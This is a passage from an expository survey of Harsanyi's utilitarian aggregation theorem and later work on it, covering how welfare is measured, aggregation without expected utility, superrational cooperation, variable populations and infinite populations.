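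On this definition, the welfare levels in the example become 6.3 and 6.3 in one outcome and 10 and 0 in the other. The utilitarian then agrees that the equal outcome is better, and a prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises differs from the utilitarian only in terminology.

The reply works only if there is no other good way to measure welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several candidates. We could count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or measure what happens in her brain when she is happy, but both methods assume that only pleasure matters. We could ask how many years in one condition are as good for her as one year in another, but this assumes that an extra year never becomes less valuable as a life gets longer.

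A more promising method is to compare changes directly, by asking whether moving from x to y would be a greater improvement for someone than moving from z to w. If these judgments are consistent, they determine the sizes of the gaps in welfare without any gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the method makes no substantive assumptions about welfare. So if people can make such comparisons reliably, Sen's question has a definite meaning, and utility might turn out not to match welfare.

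### Fleurbaey and Mongin's utilitarian observer

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's demand for an independent notion of welfare. They start with a classical utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. At first they assume only that each person's welfare and utility rank these outcomes in the same order. Their key assumption is that the utilitarian can extend his ranking to lotteries so that it satisfies expected utility theory and treats two lotteries as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them.

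We can see why this rules out square roots:

1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's extended ranking has to follow a weighted sum of people's utilities. By impartiality, we can give Ann and Bob equal weights in this example.
2. He considers 25 each exactly as good as 50 for Ann and 0 for Bob, since both total 50.
3. If utility were the square root of welfare, the sums of utilities would be 5 + 5 = 10 and about 7.1 + 0 = 7.1, so the two outcomes could not be equally good.

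Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if the functions are continuous and people's interests vary enough, only a straight-line relationship avoids this kind of conflict. Anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes that involve no risk by a weighted sum of welfare, although the weights may be unequal.

But a utilitarian might deny that his ranking can be extended this way. Suppose everyone would be better off, by the square-root measure, with a guaranteed welfare of 40 than with a coin toss between 100 and 0. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare will choose the toss for everyone, because its average is 50. He violates ex-ante Pareto but can claim to follow Bentham. Fleurbaey and Mongin think that no utilitarian theorist would reject the extension as irrelevant, and that the serious objection would be to reject the conditions on lotteries. Their argument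 answers someone who accepts those conditions and only doubts that they are relevant to utilitarianism.

Greaves objects that Fleurbaey and Mongin's independent welfare function is uninterpreted mathematics unless "welfare" already has a precise meaning. If she is right, their proof is unnecessary, because Sen's objection had no clear content. Otherwise, they provide the argument that Harsanyi left out. Caradonna and Raines offer a different answer to Weymark. For sufficiently varied groups of people who satisfy the axioms, they find that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities and their normalised logarithms are essentially the only comparable representations. This makes Harsanyi's choice of numbers less arbitrary, but it doesn't exclude the logarithms, which favour more equal outcomes.

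### Aggregation without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that much of Harsanyi's approach survives without the axioms. They begin with a single ranking of prospects for individuals, which compares different people's welfare as well as one person's. Three premises connect it to the overall ranking. We can illustrate them with the outcome in which Ann has 100 and Bob has 0:

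1. Swapping Ann's and Bob's positions makes no difference, even if we do it in only one branch of a lottery. The outcome is therefore as good as a coin toss that decides which of them gets 100.
2. Only each person's own prospect matters. That toss is therefore as good as one that gives both of them 100 or both of them 0.
3. When everyone is certain to share the same fate, the overall ranking matches the ranking for individuals.

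To compare this outcome with 40 each, we only need to ask whether getting 40 for sure is better for a person than an even chance of 100 or 0. The same method works for any finite group, and it doesn't require the ranking for individuals to satisfy completeness, continuity or independence.

Suppose Buchak's risk-weighted rule determines what is better for a person, with r(p) = p² and utility equal to welfare. The toss is then worth only 25, so 40 each, or even 30 each, is better than 100 for one person and 0 for the other. This ranking comes entirely from caution about risk rather than concern for equality, because steps 1 and 2 treat equal and unequal results alike when people's chances are the same.

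If the ranking for individuals satisfies the axioms of expected utility, the overall ranking follows the expected sum of their utilities. McCarthy and colleagues therefore reach Harsanyi's conclusion without assuming that the overall ranking satisfies those axioms. If the ranking for individuals has gaps, the overall ranking has them too. In both cases, impartiality determines how the ranking for individuals extends to the group, but the form of the overall ranking depends on what makes a gamble good for one person.

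### Adding utilities as a bargain

Agents can also have a practical reason to maximise a sum. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) considers agents who reason so similarly that if one cooperates, the others probably do too. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation for this reason superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to civilisations in distant parts of a very large universe, which could never communicate. He argues that to get the full benefit of cooperating, they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions.

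Suppose each of two civilisations can produce either 2 units of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. Each gets 2 units if both pursue only their own aims, and 3 if both maximise the sum of what the two get.

This argument doesn't involve welfare. The utility functions could represent a love of art or a hatred of broken promises. Each civilisation adopts their sum because it expects to do better by its own standards, so an agent with no similar partners would have no such reason to adopt a sum.

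The weights still matter, since an agent gains from a compromise only if it does better than it would alone. Suppose Ann and Bob would get 3 and 2 without an agreement. If they rescale their utilities to run from 0 to 1 and include an outcome where Bob gets −4, the outcome with the highest sum gives Ann 10 and Bob 1 on the original scales. Bob would do better to refuse, since he gets 2 without an agreement.

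### When different people might exist

Harsanyi's theorem applies to outcomes with the same people in them. If we compare populations of different sizes, the constants added to each person's utility no longer cancel out. Two people with a utility of 5 each have a total of 10, and three people with a utility of 3 each have a total of 9. If we add 2 to every utility, the totals become 14 and 15, reversing the order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms permit either scale, so they don't determine which population is better.

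Total and average utilitarianism can also rank outcomes differently. A million people at a welfare level of 10 have a far higher total than one person at 11, but a lower average. Ranking by the total leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Ranking by the average strangely implies that a million people at −99 would be a better outcome than one person at −100.

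We can't settle the matter by extending the Pareto principle. Suppose one outcome is better than another if it is better for everyone who exists in both:

| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 2 | 1 | does not exist |
| Outcome 2 | does not exist | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome 3 | 1 | does not exist | 2 |

Outcome 2 is better than outcome 1 for Bob, outcome 3 is better than outcome 2 for Cat, and outcome 1 is better than outcome 3 for Ann, so the ranking is a cycle. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) attributes a problem of this kind to Larry Temkin and notes that it needs only three possible people.

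McCarthy and colleagues treat non-existence as one more state a person could be in. Their theorem then extends to populations of different sizes, with one mild further condition. Some views about how non-existence compares with a life lead to versions of average utilitarianism. Others lead to critical-level utilitarianism, on which an extra life improves an outcome only if its welfare exceeds a certain level.

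### Populations without limit

If there is no limit on how many people could exist, total welfare has no upper limit, even if no single life can have welfare above 1. Suppose a prospect has a 1/2 probability of two people, each with welfare 1, a 1/4 probability of four such people, a 1/8 probability of eight, and so on. Its expected total welfare is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A total utilitarian therefore faces the St Petersburg problem in their theory of value and cannot satisfy Savage's axioms for every such prospect.

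Average welfare is 1 in every outcome of this example, so an average utilitarian avoids the problem. But if only the average matters, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that separability excludes this dependence.

With infinitely many people, the sum may not distinguish outcomes at all. If everyone has a welfare of 1, the total is infinite, and it is no greater if everyone has 2. We might hope to rank such outcomes by combining Pareto with anonymity, which treats two outcomes as equally good if they have the same welfare levels in a different order. But these principles conflict. Suppose there is a person for every whole number, positive and negative:

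| Person | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |

Moving everyone's welfare one place to the right turns the first row into the second, so anonymity implies that the two outcomes are equally good. But person 1 is worse off in the second and nobody is better off, so Pareto implies that the second outcome is worse.

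*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) replaces anonymity with a weaker requirement. If we rearrange the people in two outcomes in the same way, the ranking of the outcomes must not change. Pareto satisfies this, because moving both rows one place to the right still leaves one person worse off in the second row.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) also keeps Pareto. It measures total value with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes, so adding one happy person can increase an infinite total. Rearranging people can change the total only if infinitely many of them move. The theory would need much more work before it could apply to a universe where relativity holds.

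An agent who must assign a single real number to every outcome has fewer options. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) study infinite sequences with one welfare level for each period. Under weak Pareto, an outcome is better if it has higher welfare in every period. They find that a real-valued function can satisfy anonymity and a version of this principle only if the possible welfare levels contain no set ordered like the integers. The whole numbers from 0 to 10 meet this condition, but the real numbers from 0 to 1 do not, because they include the sequence …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

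The function they construct gives the same number to a sequence and any rearrangement of it, however many periods the rearrangement affects. It must therefore ignore some losses, such as person 1's in the table.

Harsanyi's result also changes form for infinite populations. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove that if two options rank equally overall whenever they rank equally for every individual, some linear function of the individual values represents the overall ranking. For a finite population that meets their further Pareto conditions, this function is a sum. For an infinite population, a linear function need not be a sum, and it may give zero weight to every change that affects only finitely many people.
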